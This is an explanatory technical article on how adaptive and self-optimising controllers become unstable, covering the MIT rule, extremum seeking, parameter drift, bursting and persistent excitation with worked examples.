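# Instability in adaptive and self-optimising control: how controllers that change themselves can fail

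## What is an adaptive control loop, and when is it called unstable?

Adaptive control is the branch of control engineering that deals with controllers that change their own settings while they run. It grew out of work on aircraft autopilots in the 1950s. A fast aircraft responds very differently to its control surfaces at low and high speeds, so constant settings suited only a small part of its speed range. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) traces the field from those autopilots to ships, paper machines, cement mills, diesel engines and unmanned aircraft.

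An adaptive controller can compensate for ageing, damage or a change of load without an engineer retuning it. But the rule that changes its settings becomes part of the loop it adjusts, and can make that loop unstable. Anderson (2005), in *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, reviewed several designs that went unstable for reasons nobody had recognised at first, and concluded that practitioners had good reason to distrust adaptive control.

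### The vocabulary of a control loop

Engineers call the physical system being controlled the plant. One example is a room with an electric radiator. Every extra 100 watts of heating eventually makes the room one degree warmer. The room completes about 63 per cent of any temperature change in an hour, and warm air takes ten minutes to reach the thermometer. A controller reads the thermometer and adds 500 watts to the radiator's usual output for each degree below the target, or subtracts 500 watts for each degree above it. This is called feedback, because a measurement of the result alters the input. The controller's gain is 500 watts per degree. Multiplying it by the room's gain, one degree per 100 watts, gives a loop gain of 5.

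If the radiator's power rises and falls in a slow sine wave, the temperature follows the same wave, smaller and later. Phase lag is how late it is, measured in degrees, with 360° for a full cycle. The warming of the room adds at most 90° of lag, but the ten-minute delay adds more as the wave gets faster. At a period of about 38 minutes the total reaches 180°, so a correction meant to oppose the swing arrives half a cycle late and reinforces it. The swings die out if the gain is below about 1,000 watts per degree and grow if it is above that.

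The controller with a gain of 500 therefore has a gain margin of 2, so its gain could double before the loop became unstable. Its phase margin is about 55°, which another twelve minutes of delay would reduce to zero. Engineers use these stability margins to allow for error in the model. *Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) makes the general point that a correction with the right sign for slow changes can still destabilise a loop if there is delay or too much gain.

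A transfer function describes how a linear plant responds to every frequency. It is a fraction whose numerator and denominator are polynomials in a variable s, which stands for differentiation with respect to time. With time in minutes and the delay left out, the room's transfer function is 0.01/(60s + 1). The poles are the values of s that make the denominator zero, and the room has one, at −1/60. A pole at p contributes a term that behaves like e^(pt), which decays if the real part of p is negative and grows if it is positive. The zeros are the values of s that make the numerator zero, and each corresponds to a pattern of input that the plant does not pass on to its output.

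### Fixed, scheduled and adaptive controllers

A fixed controller keeps its gain of 500 watts per degree whatever happens to the room. Gain scheduling is a little more flexible, because the designer works out a set of gains in advance and the controller chooses among them using a measured condition, such as an aircraft's airspeed. The schedule doesn't depend on how well the controller is performing, so the controller doesn't correct a wrong gain.

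Direct adaptation changes the controller's parameters in response to performance. Its standard form is model reference adaptive control, in which the designer specifies a reference model, a simulated system that responds as the plant should. An adaptive law then adjusts the controller's gains based on the difference between the plant's output and the model's. Indirect adaptation estimates the plant's parameters from measured inputs and outputs, then computes a controller as if those estimates were true, an approach called certainty equivalence.

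Engineers usually classify the self-tuning regulator as indirect adaptation, although the label is imprecise. The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) traces the term "self-tuning" to Åström and Wittenmark in 1973, and notes that their best-known design, which minimises the variance of the output, estimates the controller's parameters directly. Researchers took some years to recognise that this regulator and the discrete-time version of model reference control belong to one family. This matters for stability because a weakness in one design often appears in the other.

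### The simplest adaptive loop

One state and one unknown are enough to show how adaptation works. Let the plant be

dy/dt = a·y + u,

where y is the quantity to hold at zero, u is the control input and a is an unknown constant. If a is positive, the plant left alone runs away exponentially. With the feedback u = −k·y the loop becomes dy/dt = (a − k)·y, which has its pole at a − k. Any fixed k greater than a will do, but the designer does not know a. The adaptive law therefore raises the gain for as long as y differs from zero:

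dk/dt = γ·y².

The positive number γ is the adaptation gain. The plant is linear, and so is the feedback at any instant. But the whole loop is nonlinear because k depends on y and also multiplies it, so doubling the initial disturbance no longer doubles the response.

To prove stability, Lyapunov's method looks for an energy-like quantity that can never increase. Lecture notes in the University of Illinois' *Adaptive Control* first try y²/2 for a loop of this kind. It fails, because its rate of change is (a − k)·y², which is positive whenever the gain is still too low. The remedy is to count the error in the gain as well. Choose any positive number m, let k* = a + m be a gain that would be sufficient, and define

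V = y²/2 + (k − k*)²/(2γ).

Differentiating and substituting the two equations of the loop gives

dV/dt = (a − k)·y² + (k − k*)·y² = (a − k*)·y² = −m·y².

The changing gain k has dropped out because the adaptive law has the form needed to cancel it. Since V never increases, y and k stay bounded. Integrating the last equation shows that the total of y² over all time is at most V(0)/m, where V(0) is the starting value of V. Because y² has a finite total and a bounded rate of change, it must go to zero (Barbalat's lemma), and so must y. The controller doesn't use k* or m, which appear only in the proof.

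The proof does not show how large y becomes on the way. In this example we can calculate the peak exactly, because γ·y² + (k − a)² stays constant. If k starts below a, y peaks when k passes a. The table uses a = 3 per second and starts from y = 1 and k = 0.

| Adaptation gain γ | Peak of y | Final gain k |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 30.0 | 6.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 6.2 |
| 100 | 1.04 | 13.4 |

Slow adaptation lets the plant diverge for longer before the gain is high enough to stabilise it. Fast adaptation keeps the peak low but raises the gain further than necessary, which would reduce the stability margin in a plant with delay, like the room. The value at which k settles does not reveal a in any of the three runs. According to the University of Illinois notes, this controller searches through gains until it finds one that works, rather than estimating a, and its transients may be poor. Annaswamy and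 Fradkov see an advantage in separating control from learning, because good tracking does not require correct parameters. Finding the correct parameters requires persistent excitation, meaning signals that vary enough, for long enough, to identify every unknown.

### What the proofs of the late 1970s assumed

Full stability proofs for plants with many states arrived only at the end of the 1970s. They cover any initial state and any initial parameters, provided that the plant meets a short set of conditions:

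- The designer knows the relative degree of the plant, the number of its poles minus the number of its zeros.
- The designer knows an upper limit on the number of poles, called the order of the plant.
- The designer knows the sign of the plant's gain, that is, whether a push on the input moves the output up or down.
- All the zeros are stable (they have negative real parts).
- No disturbance acts on the plant or its measurements, and the unknown parameters are constant.

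The designer uses the limit on the order to determine how many adjustable parameters the controller needs. If it has too few, no setting of them will make the plant behave like the reference model.

The sign of the gain determines whether adaptation helps or harms. If the sign is reversed in the scalar example, so that dy/dt = 3y − u, while the adaptive law with γ = 1 and the starting values stay the same, each rise in k makes y grow faster, which makes k rise faster still. Both become infinite after about 0.62 seconds. In a linear loop, signals may grow exponentially, but they are finite at every moment.

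Stable zeros matter because a controller that makes the plant copy a reference model has to cancel the plant's zeros with its own poles. Cancelling an unstable zero puts an unstable pole in the controller. The output may then follow the model well while the control input grows without limit.

Many of the problems described later arise from the relative degree, which is the number of stages of accumulation between the input and the output. If the radiator heats the air at once, the room has one pole, no zeros and a relative degree of one. If the radiator's metal must warm up first, the relative degree is two. Each stage adds as much as 90° of lag to a fast sine wave.

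An adaptive law multiplies the error by another measured signal and accumulates the product. If both signals are sine waves of the same frequency and one lags the other by an angle φ, the average of their product is proportional to cos φ. When the lag is less than 90°, this average has the right sign, so the parameter moves in the right direction overall. Beyond 90°, the sign reverses and the law moves the parameter the wrong way.

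The proofs require the transfer function from parameter errors to output error to be positive real, meaning that it is stable and its phase stays within 90° either way at every frequency. They use the strict form of this property, which adds a small safety margin. The scalar example meets the requirement because, with the gain at k*, this transfer function is 1/(s + m), a single stage. Annaswamy and Fradkov explain that, in practical terms, the adjustment should be based on an error that does not lag far behind the incoming data. For plants with a higher relative degree, theorists restored the property by adding an auxiliary signal to the error. This made the controller more complicated and still required the relative degree to be known.

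Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, objected that this requires knowledge no designer has. Models of physical systems are least accurate about phase at high frequencies, yet the proofs constrain the phase at all frequencies. The corresponding assumption for controllers that work in discrete time steps looks even stranger, because the plant's delay must equal a whole number of sampling periods and the designer must know that number. The proofs were mathematically sound, but real plants do not meet their conditions.

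### Kinds of instability

A resting state is stable if every motion that starts close enough to it stays close, and asymptotically stable if those motions also return to it. For a linear plant with a fixed linear controller, stability depends only on the poles of the loop. An outside disturbance may make the output worse but cannot make a stable loop unstable. Rohrs and colleagues stressed that the stability of an adaptive loop, by contrast, depends on the commands and disturbances that enter it. The same controller on the same plant can therefore be stable under one command and unstable under another.

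Divergence is the plainest case: some signal or parameter grows without limit, as in the example with the reversed sign.

Parameter drift is harder to notice. It is a slow movement of the controller's parameters that does not improve control and may end in instability. If the sensor in the scalar example has a constant offset of 0.1, with a = 3 and γ = 1 as before, the measured y never quite reaches zero, so dk/dt is never zero and the gain keeps rising. After a day k is about 32, and after a hundred days it is about 136. Between those times the true error falls only from 0.110 to 0.102, and it can never fall below the offset. Anyone watching the output would see nothing wrong. Annaswamy and Fradkov compare drift to wind-up, in which an ordinary controller keeps accumulating an error it cannot remove, although an adaptive law stores the accumulated value as a gain.

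In temporary instability, the loop temporarily has parameters that would make it unstable if they were held fixed, and the signals grow until adaptation moves the parameters out of that region. This happens in the scalar loop whenever k starts below a. A smaller initial disturbance barely lowers the peak. With γ = 1, the peak is still 3.0 when y starts at 0.001 instead of 1, but it comes later because y takes longer to grow large enough for the adaptive law to take effect.

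The classical theorems guarantee that signals stay bounded and that the error eventually vanishes. The run in the table that peaks at 30 meets both conditions, so its temporary instability is not a failure by that standard. But a bounded signal can still be large enough to destroy the plant. If y were the pitch angle of an aircraft in degrees, an upset of one degree would have grown to thirty before the controller recovered. A useful guarantee has to limit the size of the transient as well as ensure that signals stay bounded.

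### Three time scales

Whether an adaptive loop gets into such trouble depends a good deal on the relative speeds of its parts. An engineer can separate three time scales: how quickly the control loop settles, how quickly the controller learns and changes its parameters (identification), and how quickly the plant changes. In the heated room, the loop might settle in an hour or two, the adaptive law might revise the gain over several days, and the room's heat loss might change with the seasons. With that ordering, an engineer can treat the gain as constant while checking the loop, and the usual stability margins still apply.

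The scalar example has no such separation. With γ = 1, the gain climbs from 0 to 6 in a little over a second, while the loop at its final gain settles with a time constant of about a third of a second. The loop's pole moves almost as fast as the signal whose behaviour it is supposed to determine, so a stability margin calculated at one instant is a poor guide to the next. The Lyapunov proof does not need the separation here, but only because the plant is so simple and its model is exact.

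Adapting too slowly can also cause trouble. If the plant changes faster than the controller can identify it, the controller's parameter estimates are always out of date. *Physical AI* notes that proofs for constant parameters do not carry over unchanged to this situation. When the designer can bound how fast the plant changes, the theory typically gives a bound on the remaining error rather than convergence to zero.

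## Why can a loop that tunes itself quickly destabilise a stable system?

An adaptive law closes a second feedback loop around the plant. The error changes a parameter, the parameter changes the plant's output, and the output changes the error. Like the thermostat loop in the heated room, the second loop has a gain and a phase lag, and it becomes unstable if the gain is too high for the lag. But its gain depends on the size of the signals in it, which the designer does not choose.

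### The MIT rule

Engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology devised the MIT rule around 1960. The X-15 rocket aircraft dates from the same period, but its gain changer worked on a different principle. Anderson's review of failed designs includes the MIT rule, which failed unpredictably.

Suppose the plant's transfer function is kp·Zp(s). The designer knows Zp(s), which is stable, but not the positive constant kp. The reference model is km·Zp(s), and the controller multiplies the command r by an adjustable gain kc before passing it to the plant. When kc = km/kp, the controller and plant together match the model exactly. With kc held constant there is no feedback, so the system is stable whatever the value of kc.

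Let e be the plant's output minus the model's output ym. The rule reduces e²/2 by gradient descent, which means moving kc in the direction that lowers it:

dkc/dt = −g·e·(∂e/∂kc),

where g is the adaptation gain. If kc is constant, the plant's output is kp·kc·Zp(s)r. The derivative ∂e/∂kc is then kp·Zp(s)r, which equals (kp/km)·ym. The designer does not know kp/km, but it is a positive constant, so g can absorb it. That leaves

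dkc/dt = −g·e·ym.

The derivation treats kc as constant to find the slope, and the rule then changes kc. This does little harm as long as kc changes slowly compared with the plant, but the rule doesn't limit how fast kc can change.

### A larger command raises the loop gain

Let the command be a constant R. The model's output settles at km·R (g can absorb the steady-state gain of Zp as well), and the plant receives kc·R. The rule becomes

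dkc/dt = −g·km·R·(kp·R·Zp(s)kc − km·R).

This is a linear loop in kc, and its poles are the solutions of

s + g·km·kp·R²·Zp(s) = 0.

When Zp(s) = 1/(s² + as + b), with a and b positive, the equation becomes s³ + as² + bs + K = 0, where K = g·km·kp·R². At the edge of instability, two poles lie on the imaginary axis at s = ±iω. Substituting s = iω and separating the real and imaginary parts gives K = aω² and ω² = b, so the edge is at K = ab. The loop is stable when 0 < K < ab and unstable when K > ab.

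The phase lags explain this limit. Accumulating the error adds 90° of lag at every frequency, and the plant adds another 90° at ω = √b. The total lag is then 180°, as it was at the limit in the heated room, and the loop gain at that frequency is K/(ab).

The table shows how kc changes after a small upset for a = b = km = kp = 1 and g = 0.5, with time in seconds.

| Command R | K | Behaviour of kc |
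|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005 | returns with a time constant of about 200 s |
| 1 | 0.5 | oscillates every 7.3 s and dies away with a time constant of 5.7 s |
| 1.41 | 1 | oscillates every 6.3 s without growing or dying away |
| 2 | 2 | oscillates every 5.2 s and grows about 2.5 times per cycle |

The plant and the adaptation gain are the same in every row. Doubling the command from 1 to 2 makes the loop unstable because K depends on the square of R. The error is proportional to R, and the rule multiplies it by ym, which is also proportional to R.

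A smaller g would make the large command safe but slow the correction at small commands. With g = 0.125, a command of 2 behaves as a command of 1 does in the table, but correcting the gain at a command of 0.1 takes about 800 seconds. K varies by a factor of 400 over a twentyfold range of commands, so no single g suits both the smallest and the largest well.

This failure requires the second stage of lag in the plant. With only one stage, Zp(s) = 1/(s + 1), the equation becomes s² + s + K = 0, which is stable for every positive K.

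### Resonance with a varying command

A sine-wave command enters the loop twice, because the controller multiplies it by kc and the adaptive law multiplies the error by ym, a sine wave of the same frequency. The gain of the adaptive loop therefore peaks twice in each cycle of the command. A pulsing gain can build up an oscillation at half its own frequency, much as a child on a swing gains height by crouching and standing twice in each full swing. Here, kc builds up an oscillation at the frequency of the command.

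In the example with g = 0.5, a command at 0.8 radians per second is close to the natural frequency of the adaptive loop. Balancing the terms at that frequency gives a stability limit of about 1.6 for the peak command. The mean square of such a command is only 1.3, whereas the loop tolerates a constant command whose square is up to 2. A designer who tested the loop only with constant commands would overestimate its stability margin.

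### Averaging, and why slow adaptation is not always enough

In all these examples, a small enough g restores stability. Averaging, the standard method for analysing slow adaptation, explains why. If kc barely changes during one cycle of the command, its drift depends only on the average of e·ym over that cycle. As long as the plant and the model have the same Zp, their outputs are in phase, and the average moves kc towards km/kp at every frequency.

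Now suppose the designer's model is wrong about the dynamics, so that the reference model is km·Zm(s) while the plant is kp·Zp(s). For a command R·sin(ωt), the averaged rule is

dkc/dt ≈ −(g·kp·km·R²/2)·|Zp(iω)|·|Zm(iω)|·cos φ·kc + a positive constant,

where φ is the difference between the phase lags of plant and model at the frequency ω. If φ is between 90° and 270°, cos φ is negative and kc runs away exponentially. The adaptation gain multiplies the whole right-hand side, so reducing it slows the runaway without stopping it.

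Suppose the model is 1/(s + 1) and the plant has two further stages, perhaps an actuator and a sensor, each with a time constant of 0.1 seconds. Together they add 90° of lag at 10 radians per second and 127° at 20. With kp = km = 1, a command of amplitude 10 at 20 radians per second and g = 0.5, the error in kc doubles about every minute and a half. With g = 0.05, it doubles about every fifteen minutes, so someone who tested the loop for five minutes could easily mistake it for stable.

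Stability depends on all the frequencies in the command, because their average effects on the adaptation add, each in proportion to its power. Adding a constant of only 0.2 to the command makes the same loop stable, because the plant passes a constant at full strength but reduces the fast sine wave to a small fraction of its amplitude. Slow adaptation is therefore stable only if most of the power that reaches the adaptive law is at frequencies where the model's phase error is less than 90°.

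Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985) described the instability of slow adaptation as a new phenomenon. They explained that small "parasitic" time constants in the plant can destroy the positive real property that the earlier proofs relied on. Rohrs and colleagues used neglected fast dynamics of this kind in their simulations.

Mareels and Ydstie (1989), in *Global stability for an MIT rule based adaptive control*, showed that a controller based on the MIT rule can stabilise a linear plant despite unmodelled dynamics and bounded disturbances, provided that adaptation is slow and the unmodelled dynamics have a small gain. The gain condition matters here because a model error of less than 100 per cent of the modelled response at a given frequency cannot shift the phase there by as much as 90°. In the example with two extra stages, the error at 20 radians per second is about 113 per cent.

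### Loops that search for their own best operating point

The MIT rule needs a reference model, but sometimes nobody knows what the plant should do. For example, the best ignition timing for an engine and the best voltage for a solar panel change with conditions. Extremum seeking finds the best setting by varying the input slightly and measuring how the output responds.

The idea is older than the MIT rule. In 1922 the French engineer Maurice Leblanc described a way to keep a tram's circuit in resonance with an overhead line, so that the tram could draw maximum power without contact. Oliveira (2026), in *Extremum Seeking Control*, counts this among the earliest known implementations, but Tan, Moase and colleagues (2010), in *Extremum Seeking From 1922 To 2010*, suspect that nobody ever built it. Draper and Li applied the method to ignition timing in 1951.

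A plant without dynamics is enough to show the method. Suppose its output is y = 10 − (u − 3)², where u is the input. The best input is 3, but the controller does not know this. Let û be the controller's current estimate of the best input.

1. **Perturbation.** The controller applies u = û + A·sin(ωt), where A is a small amplitude. If the curve has slope D at û, the output contains a ripple of about D·A·sin(ωt). Below the optimum D is positive and the ripple is in phase with the probing signal. Above the optimum D is negative and the ripple is upside down.
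2. **Demodulation.** The controller multiplies y by A·sin(ωt). The square of a sine wave averages one half, so the average of the product is D·A²/2. Its sign tells the controller which way to go.
3. **Integration.** The controller accumulates the product according to dû/dt = g·y·A·sin(ωt). On average this gives dû/dt = g·A²·D/2, which climbs the slope.

Since D = −2(û − 3) here, the distance to the optimum shrinks at the rate g·A². With A = 0.1 and g = 1, the time constant is 100 seconds. Oliveira does the same calculation for a general quadratic curve and finds that the designer needs to know only whether the curve has a maximum or a minimum. The remaining error is of the order of A plus 1/ω.

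The average leaves out some unwanted signals. The constant 10 in the output carries no information about the slope, but the controller also multiplies it by the probing signal. At ω = 10, the resulting term makes û swing by about 0.1, as much as the probing signal does. Designers often place a high-pass filter before the multiplication to remove the constant, and a low-pass filter after it to remove the component at twice the probing frequency.

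Tan, Moase and colleagues simulated a plant that settles in about a hundredth of a second and has two peaks, about 1.1 and 1.5 high. They probed at 10 radians per second with A = 0.1. At their initial adaptation gain, the search near the higher peak had a time constant of about 1,000 seconds, about 100,000 times that of the plant. When they raised the gain tenfold, small oscillations appeared, which they attributed to the learning rate coming too close to the probing frequency. With filters, they could raise the gain another tenfold and keep the oscillations small. The search also stopped at whichever peak was uphill from its starting point, because a local slope gives no information about a higher peak elsewhere.

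### How phase lag reverses the estimated gradient

Real plants have dynamics, and the ripple reaches the output late. If the plant responds at the probing frequency with strength |G(iω)| and phase lag φ, the average product becomes

(A²/2)·D·|G(iω)|·cos φ.

This is the same cos φ that decides the fate of the MIT rule under averaging. Suppose that the curve acts on the input first and the dynamics 1/(s + 1)² follow. At frequency ω the lag is 2·arctan(ω), and |G(iω)| is 1/(1 + ω²). The controller therefore measures the true slope multiplied by

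(1 − ω²)/(1 + ω²)².

| Probing frequency (rad/s) | Measured slope for a true slope of 1 |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0 |
| 1.73 | −0.125 |
| 3 | −0.08 |

Probing faster gives more measurements per minute, but above 1 radian per second the measured slope has the wrong sign and the loop moves away from the maximum. Lowering the adaptation gain would only slow this movement. A designer who knew the plant's lag could correct the sign by delaying the multiplying signal by the same amount, but this would require a model of the plant's dynamics, which extremum seeking is meant to make unnecessary.

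### The theorem of Krstić and Wang

Engineers used extremum seeking for decades without a general proof that it was stable. Krstic and Wang announced the first such proof in *Design and stability analysis of extremum seeking feedback for general nonlinear systems* (1997). Earlier work had modelled the plant as a fixed curve, possibly with linear dynamics attached, but they allowed a general nonlinear plant. They published the full version in 2000 as *Stability of extremum seeking feedback for general nonlinear dynamic systems*.

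Their theorem makes three assumptions about the plant. Each constant input has a corresponding steady state, which varies smoothly with the input. The plant returns exponentially to that state after a small disturbance, at a rate that does not depend on the input. The curve of steady-state output against input has a maximum, where its slope is zero and its curvature is negative.

Under these assumptions, a loop that starts close enough to the optimum converges exponentially to a small neighbourhood of it if the probing amplitude, probing frequency and adaptation gain are all small enough. The designer can make the neighbourhood as small as desired by reducing these settings further.

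The proof relies on two separations of time scale. The plant must settle much faster than the probing signal changes, so that the output stays close to the steady-state curve. The probing signal must also change much faster than the filters and the estimate û, so that averaging is valid. The plant's dynamics therefore put an upper limit on the probing speed, whereas only the equipment would limit it for a plant without dynamics.

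Separating the three time scales makes the search slow. If "much faster" means ten times faster, a plant that settles in an hour needs probing on a scale of ten hours and learning on a scale of a hundred. *Extremum Seeking (ES) is Practically Stable Whenever Model-Based ES is Stable* (2025) notes that hardware limits the fastest time scale, and that the gaps between the three then limit how quickly the parameters can converge. It addresses this with a design that removes the middle time scale.

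The theorem is local, and it does not specify how close to the optimum the loop must start. Tan, Nešić and Mareels (2006), in *On non-local stability properties of extremum seeking control*, proved that suitable settings exist for any bounded region of starting points and any desired final accuracy. They needed stronger assumptions, including that the slope points towards the maximum from everywhere. The designer must also choose the settings in order, because the highest safe probing frequency depends on the other settings. Smaller settings typically enlarge the region of safe starting points but slow the search.

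Slower tuning can also be unsafe, as in other adaptive loops. *A Model-Free Extremum Seeking Controller* (2025) covers an optimum that moves, as in a chemical reaction under changing conditions, and its theorem sets both a lower and an upper limit on one of the tuning parameters.

### Settling at the wrong operating point

Engineers sometimes break these conditions knowingly. Trollberg and Jacobsen (2013), in *Multiple Stationary Solutions to the Extremum Seeking Control Problem*, began with a biological process that removes ammonium from wastewater. The bacteria grow in films and respond so slowly that probing even more slowly would be impractical. In simulations with faster probing, the controller often came close to the optimum, but from some starting points it settled far from it.

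Trollberg and Jacobsen traced this to the average product. The estimate û stops moving wherever that average is zero, which happens if the plant does not respond to the probing or if the total lag of the plant and the high-pass filter is 90°. In many plants the lag changes with the operating point, so a 90° lag can occur at a point unrelated to the optimum.

A small example shows how even the "right" resting point moves. Suppose that near its optimum a plant responds to small changes like (D + s)/(s + 1)², where D is again the slope of the steady-state curve. The s in the numerator stands for a brief response that persists even where the slope is zero. Ignoring the filters, the average product vanishes at

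D = −2ω²/(1 − ω²).

When the loop probes at 0.1 radians per second, it settles where the slope is −0.02, just past the maximum. At 0.5 radians per second, it settles where the slope is −0.67, which may be far past the maximum. For slow probing, the error grows as the square of the frequency, which agrees with an earlier analysis that Trollberg and Jacobsen cite.

In their simulated tubular reactor, which turns one substance into another and loses some of it to a side reaction, the loop had three resting points at some probing frequencies. One of the stable ones gave less than 10 per cent of the best yield, even with fairly slow probing. In *Non-Uniqueness of Stationary Solutions in Extremum Seeking Control*, Trollberg and Jacobsen (2018) later found at least five resting points, several of them stable, in a model of a chemical reactor with realistic settings. This can happen even when the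 steady-state curve has only one peak.

This failure is harder to notice than an oscillation because all the signals stay bounded, the estimate settles, and an operator who does not know the best possible yield has nothing to compare the result with. It does not contradict the theorem of Krstić and Wang, which establishes only that a good resting point exists and attracts nearby motions.

### When something else changes the output

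Extremum seeking also assumes that changes in the output at the probing frequency come from the probing. Tan and colleagues warn in their survey that a disturbance correlated with the probing signal can make the controller infer the wrong direction. One application they list is maximum power tracking, which adjusts a solar panel's voltage to draw as much power as possible. Changes in sunlight also affect that power.

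A simple tracker might change the voltage in steps of 0.5 volts, compare the power before and after, and continue in the same direction if the power has risen. If the voltage is already too high, another step up would reduce the power by, say, 0.5 watts. But if a thinning cloud adds 2 watts between the two readings, the tracker records a gain of 1.5 watts and raises the voltage again. It keeps moving away from the optimum until the sunlight no longer increases fast enough to offset the loss from each step. When a cloud thickens instead, every reading is lower than the last, so the tracker reverses at each step and makes no progress.

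Sine-wave probing is less affected by a steady change in sunlight, because multiplying by a sine wave largely averages the change out. It is still vulnerable to disturbances at the probing frequency. If the output contains an extra d·sin(ωt), the loop settles where A·D + d = 0, at a slope of −d/A. On the earlier curve, with A = 0.1, a disturbance of only 0.02 moves the resting point from 3 to 3.1. Slower learning would not help, because the resting point does not depend on the adaptation gain. A larger probing amplitude would reduce the error, but the panel would then spend more time away from its best voltage. Two neighbouring panels that share a circuit and probe at the same frequency could disturb each other in this way.

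Slow learning helps if the disturbance and the probing signal have different frequencies, because their product averages to zero over a long enough time. Tan, Moase and colleagues simulated a loop that probed at 1 radian per second, with a disturbance about as large as the signal itself at 9.4 radians per second. The loop still came close to its optimum. The closer the two frequencies are, the longer the average takes to reach zero, and the slower the learning has to be.

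## Why can an adaptive loop run quietly for days and then burst into oscillation?

An adaptive loop can control its plant well for days, oscillate violently for a short time, and then recover without help. Engineers call this bursting. It occurred in telephone echo cancellers, which are adaptive filters that subtract an estimate of the echo from the line. Sethares, Johnson and Rohrs (1989), in *Bursting in adaptive hybrids*, described cancellers on short telephone circuits that suppressed the echo for long periods between brief spells of wild oscillation. They traced the bursts to an imbalance of excitation and to the feedback loop around the adaptive filter.

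Anderson had already explained the mechanism in *Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena* (1985), which found bursting in several widely used estimation algorithms.

### What a constant set point leaves undetermined

Take a plant with two unknown constants,

dy/dt + c·y = b·u,

and an indirect adaptive controller, which estimates b and c as b̂ and ĉ. The designer wants any deviation from the set point r to die away as e^(−d·t), where d is the desired bandwidth. The controller therefore applies

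u = (ĉ·y − d·(y − r))/b̂.

Once y has settled at r, dy/dt is zero and the plant's equation reduces to c·r = b·u. The measurements then determine only the ratio b/c. If b and c are both 1, estimates of 2 and 2 fit the data perfectly, and so do −0.1 and −0.1. The adaptive law corrects estimates whose ratio is wrong, because they produce a prediction error. But it does not correct changes that leave the ratio the same, so noise makes the estimates drift.

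To find how the real loop behaves, substitute the controller into the plant:

dy/dt = −c·y + (b/b̂)·(ĉ·y − d·(y − r)).

On the line, b·ĉ/b̂ equals c, so the terms in c·y cancel and leave

dy/dt = −(b·d/b̂)·(y − r).

The true closed-loop pole is at −b·d/b̂ rather than the intended −d. The output stays at r for any estimates on the line, so a steady output doesn't show that the pole has moved.

Let b = c = 1 and d = 5, with time in seconds. If b̂ drifts to 2, the pole is at −2.5, and the loop is half as fast as intended but stable. If b̂ drifts to −0.1, the pole is at +50, and any deviation from the set point doubles every 14 milliseconds.

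b̂ has to pass through zero to become negative, and the controller's gain grows without limit as b̂ approaches zero. A real loop usually fails before b̂ gets there. With correct estimates, the feedback gain is 4 and the loop tolerates an unmodelled delay of 0.47 seconds. At b̂ = 0.1, the gain is 49 and a delay of 0.033 seconds destabilises the loop.

Control in discrete time steps leaves even less room for estimation error. Annaswamy and Fradkov describe Anderson's example of a controller that tries to reach the set point in a single step. If the estimates have the correct steady-state gain, each error is 1 − b/b̂ times the one before.

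| b̂ as a multiple of b | Pole in continuous time (d = 5) | Error factor per step in discrete time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −2.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | −5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −10 | −1 |
| 0.4 | −12.5 | −1.5 |
| −0.1 | +50 | 11 |

When b̂ has fallen to half the true value, the factor is −1, so the error changes sign at every step without shrinking. Annaswamy and Fradkov identify this as the point where bursting occurs. If b̂ falls slightly further, the oscillation grows.

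The quiet period can be long because random steps cover distance slowly. If noise moves b̂ by about 0.001 each second in a random direction, drifting from 1 to 0.5 typically takes (0.5/0.001)² seconds, or about three days. With steps half as large, it takes about twelve days.

### Why the burst ends

Suppose the set point is 1 and both estimates in the continuous loop have drifted to −0.1. While y stays at the set point, its predicted and measured rates of change are both zero. A small disturbance then raises y to 1.02, and the controller responds with u = 2.02. The estimated model predicts that y will fall at 0.1 units per second, but y rises at 1 unit per second.

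The measurements at the set point gave one equation, b − c = 0. The new measurement gives a second, 2.02·b − 1.02·c = 1, and together they have only the solution b = c = 1. The oscillation supplies the missing information, and the adaptive law uses the large prediction error to move the estimates back towards their true values. Once the loop settles, the second equation disappears and the drift starts again. Hovd and Bitmead describe the same cycle for plants of any order in *Directional Leakage and Parameter Drift*. The drift does no harm until the estimates approach a model that the input can hardly control.

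Reducing the noise does not necessarily make the bursts smaller. In *Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms*, Tsakalis (1997) considered estimators that would find the true parameters if the data were noise-free and sufficiently varied. He proved that arbitrarily small disturbances can make them burst, and that the worst burst does not shrink to zero as the disturbance does. Its size depends on the range of parameters the designer considers possible and on the size of the signals. When the signals in the loop are small, a small disturbance is enough to make one plant behave like another.

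Tsakalis simulated such a burst with the plant dy/dt = u + disturbance, for which the ideal feedback was u = −y plus the command. For 85 time units the command was small and the disturbance equalled −5y, up to a limit of 0.5 in size. The disturbance was stabilising the plant, so the adaptive law moved the feedback gain from −1 towards +4, which together with the −5 gave the intended response. Then the disturbance stopped and the command increased. With a gain near +4, the loop was unstable and the output burst. Tsakalis repeated the two phases, and the bursts did not die out. He designed the disturbance to cause them, so the simulation gives no estimate of how often ordinary noise would do so.

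### Persistent excitation

Persistent excitation is the condition that rules out this kind of drift. Let w(t) be the list of measured signals that multiply the unknown parameters, which for the plant above is (u, −y). The signals are persistently exciting if there are a window length T and a positive number α such that

∫ from t to t+T of (v·w(τ))² dτ ≥ α

for every starting time t and every list v of unit length.

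Here v is a direction in which the estimates might be wrong, and v·w is the prediction error that a unit error in that direction would cause. The inequality requires every combination of parameter errors to produce a noticeable prediction error within every window of length T. At a constant set point of 1, w is (1, −1). If both estimates are too high by the same amount, v is proportional to (1, 1), so v·w is zero and the integral stays at zero however long the window is.

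A designer can't easily check this inequality in advance, because w contains signals from inside the adaptive loop. Boyd and Sastry (1986), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Parameter Convergence in Adaptive Control*, turned it into a condition on the command. For model reference control of a plant that meets the classical assumptions, the parameters converge exponentially to their correct values if and only if the command's spectrum contains at least as many lines as there are unknown parameters. A constant counts as one line and a sine wave as two, because the response to a sine wave has both an amplitude and a phase. So one sine wave is enough for two unknowns, and a constant plus a sine wave is enough for three.

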